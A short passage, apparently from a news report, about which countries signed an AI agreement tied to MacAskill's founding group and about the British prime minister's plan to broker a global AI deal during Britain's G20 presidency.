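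The signatories also show how far MacAskill's founding group is from a common position. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan did not. Neither did China, France or India. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.
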